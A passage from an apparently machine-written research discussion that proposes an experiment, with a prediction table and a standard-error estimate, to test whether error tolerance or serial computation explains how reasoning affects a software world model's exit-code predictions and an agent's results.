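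Error tolerance and serial computation can both account for SWE-World's results, but an experiment could distinguish between them. Researchers would collect programs that agents had run in real containers and make two versions of each, one that works silently and one that prints its intermediate values. Both versions would end with the same result and exit code. The world model would predict each version's outcome with and without reasoning, and the researchers would compare its predicted exit codes with the real ones.

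An agent would also work with the predictions under two conditions. In one, it could rerun commands and inspect files as usual, and in the other, it would have to act on the first output it received.

| Measurement | If error tolerance hides the gain | If serial computation determines the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exit-code accuracy | Reasoning raises it clearly, even where the agent's results barely change | Reasoning raises it most for long, silent programs |
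| Effect of printing intermediate values | No particular change in the gain | The gain shrinks |
| Effect of preventing the agent from checking | The agent benefits much more from reasoning | No particular change beyond the gain in accuracy |

Both explanations could be right. But if reasoning left exit-code accuracy unchanged, there would be little improvement for the agent's tolerance to obscure. The first comparison could start with Sun and colleagues' existing data, which include the real exit codes. With 2,000 commands and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 percentage points if the predictions were independent, compared with 3.1 points for their test on 500 issues. Commands from the same issue are related, so a study would need to sample many issues.
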